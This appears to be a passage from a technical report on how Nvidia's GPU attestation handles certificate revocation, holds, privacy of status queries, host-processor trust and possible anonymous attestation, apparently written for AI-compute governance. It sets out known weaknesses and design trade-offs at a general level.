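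Nvidia also signs the reference values, and the verifier checks the signing certificates with the status service too. Nvidia can therefore revoke a driver or firmware version, so that every GPU running it fails verification until its owner installs another version. Intel similarly downgrades processors that lack a security fix.

### Good, revoked, unknown or on hold

The status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for a certificate, and both revoked and unknown certificates fail the check. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a separate error code for each failure, and in both cases the remote service returns an empty result.

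A revocation can include a reason, and one standard reason is "certificate hold". Red Hat's *Revoking certificates and issuing CRLs*, a general manual for certificate software, explains that verifiers treat a certificate on hold as revoked, but that its issuer may later make it valid again.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which defines the fields of an attestation result, includes a warning for certificates on hold. The verifier can choose to ignore the hold. Nvidia's newer command-line tool rejects certificates on hold by default but has a setting that lets attestation continue. Because the verifier's settings determine whether a hold blocks attestation, a regulator that wanted holds enforced would have to run the check itself or specify the settings for others.

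The holds that Nvidia documents apply to software. An older tool describes the same setting only for certificates in the reference-value files, and Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* refers to a hold as a status of these files. The guides don't explain when Nvidia would put a single GPU on hold or how its owner could get the hold lifted.

For a revoked GPU, the troubleshooting guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. Nvidia also advises replacing a device whose certificate has expired or is invalid. This advice is sensible for a customer who rents a machine and can ask for another. An owner who thinks the revocation is a mistake gets a support address but no appeal procedure.

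### Stolen and smuggled GPUs

Nvidia's attestation guides, white paper and release notes don't report that Nvidia has revoked any individual GPU, or say whether it would revoke a stolen or smuggled one. Such a rule would naturally belong in the certificate policies for device identities that Nvidia lists on its site.

This silence is weak evidence that no revocations have happened. The status service reports on one certificate at a time, and the serial number in Nvidia's sample query is 64 bits long, so an outsider can't find revoked chips by trying every number. Nvidia could have revoked thousands of GPUs, and only people who tried to verify them would have noticed.

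The existing system could exclude a diverted chip based on paperwork alone, without the chip having to sign anything or be switched on. Each GPU has an embedded identifier, and Nertney explains that Nvidia's identity service can use it to retrieve the chip's certificate. Nvidia would also need a record linking this identifier to the serial number on an invoice. The internet certificate standard already includes a suitable reason for revocation, "privilege withdrawn".

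Revoking an H100 would have limited effect, because the chip can run with confidential computing turned off, and its owner then has no need to attest. Customers may not notice a revocation either. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that ordinary tenants cannot access the manufacturer's attestation on many rented accelerators.

### What a status query reveals

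Nvidia learns from each query about a device identity certificate which chip somebody is checking, when, and from which internet address. If a data centre checks 10,000 GPUs once a day, Nvidia receives 3.65 million such queries a year. The address may belong to an intermediary, such as Intel's attestation service, which forwards GPU reports to Nvidia. But Intel strongly recommends that customers supply an Nvidia access key for production use, because Nvidia may otherwise restrict their requests. Intel passes this key on, so Nvidia can still identify the customer's account.

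The choice of verifier determines how much more Nvidia learns:

| Where the check takes place | What Nvidia receives | When a revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's remote service | The whole report and the chip's certificates | At the next check |
| Verifier on the customer's machine | Certificate numbers and requests for reference values | At the next check |
| Verifier with a local cache | The same requests, but only when the cache refreshes | After the next refresh |
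| Site without an internet connection | Nothing at the time of the check | When somebody brings in new data |

Customers who run Nvidia's verifier locally can check an attestation report without sending it to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the verifier still relies on the company's online services for reference values and certificate status. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises service that stores both kinds of data. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it.

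Storing the answers delays revocation. In Nvidia's sample, an answer is valid for exactly 24 hours, so if a cache keeps each answer that long, a revoked chip can keep passing checks for up to a day. A stored answer also can't contain a new nonce from the verifier, so the verifier can't use a nonce to confirm that the answer is fresh.

If an isolated site receives revocation data once a week and each answer expires after 24 hours, the site must either accept expired answers six days out of seven or reject all its GPUs on those days. Nertney warns that local revocation data may be out of date.

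A downloadable revocation list like Intel's would protect privacy better, because downloading it doesn't reveal which chip somebody is checking. A certificate for one of Nvidia's firmware manifests, reproduced in the IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, gives the address of such a list, so Nvidia has the means to offer one. Alternatively, the chip's owner could fetch the signed status response and send it with the report. Nvidia would then know which chip the response was for, but not who was verifying it.

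None of these changes would hide the chip's identity from the verifier. Even a customer who sees only Nvidia's signed result receives a permanent device identifier. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns an identifier for each, so anyone who reads the result can also infer which GPUs probably share a server.

### The host processor

A GPU depends on a host processor for confidential computing. The H100 needs one with Intel's, AMD's or Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the server's operator can't read. The virtual machine runs the GPU driver, sets up encryption keys with the GPU and sends it data through an encrypted channel. *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software on such machines, therefore calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor".

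The verifier has to check two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same combination for Nvidia's newer chips. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes one design in which the program that starts the virtual machine fetches the GPU's report and adds the outcome to the report that the processor signs. In that design, the link between the two reports is only as reliable as the processor.

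If a server's operator has extracted the processor's attestation key, as researchers have done with Intel chips, the operator can run an ordinary virtual machine, forge a processor report identifying it as confidential, and attach a genuine report from an intact GPU. Both reports pass verification, and the operator can read the customer's data in the server's memory.

To fix this, the processor's manufacturer has to revoke the server's certificate. Revoking the GPU's certificate would not work, because the operator could install another GPU and continue. However, revoking the server's certificate does not affect the GPU, so the operator can move it to a server with a valid certificate. A verifier therefore needs up-to-date revocation data from both manufacturers.

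An owner could also obtain the GPU's own key. Nertney says the H100 is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks, and Intel says the same of its processors.

A regulator may not always need the processor's report. Intel also supports attestation of the GPU alone, though it warns that this is not a complete solution for confidential computing. A GPU report is enough to show that a particular chip's key signed the regulator's challenge. The regulator would also need evidence from the host to establish which program sent the GPU its work.

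### Making the chain anonymous

To make these reports anonymous, Nvidia would have to change several parts of the system:

- **The signing key.** Each GPU would need a member secret and a group credential as well as its identity key. It could present its device certificate once, at enrolment, and sign anonymously after that. New chips could have this built in. Chips already sold would need new firmware, if their hardware can run and protect it, or a trusted issuing server like OPERA's.
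- **The certificates.** The GPU could no longer show verifiers its attestation and device identity certificates, because both are unique to the chip. Verifiers would use the group's public key instead.
- **The result.** Nvidia would have to remove the device identifier. Its remote service also remembers each nonce together with a hash of the chip's public key for 24 hours, to detect replayed reports, and would need to do this without the key.
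- **The status query.** Without a serial number to look up, Nvidia would have to replace the query with another method, such as revocation tokens, signature lists, an accumulator or regular renewal.
- **The host's report.** A verifier that received an Intel server's identifying certificate with an anonymous GPU report could recognise the server and probably work out which GPUs were in it. The host would need anonymous attestation too, or the regulator would have to accept GPU reports alone.

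Some of the present revocation functions would disappear or become harder to provide:

| What is possible now | What would happen with anonymous reports |
|---|---|
| Nvidia can revoke a chip that has never signed anything | Nvidia would need a record made at enrolment, or credentials that the chip must renew |
| A revocation makes no work for other chips | Signature lists and accumulators would give every chip extra work |
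| Nvidia can put one certificate on hold and later restore it | Most methods allow this, but Nvidia could not take back a permanent token that it had published |
| A verifier can block a chip by its identifier | The verifier would need a named base or its own signature list |
| The result shows which chip failed and why | The verifier would see a failure without knowing which chip caused it |
| Nvidia can revoke a driver or firmware version | This would still work if reports continued to include the measurements |
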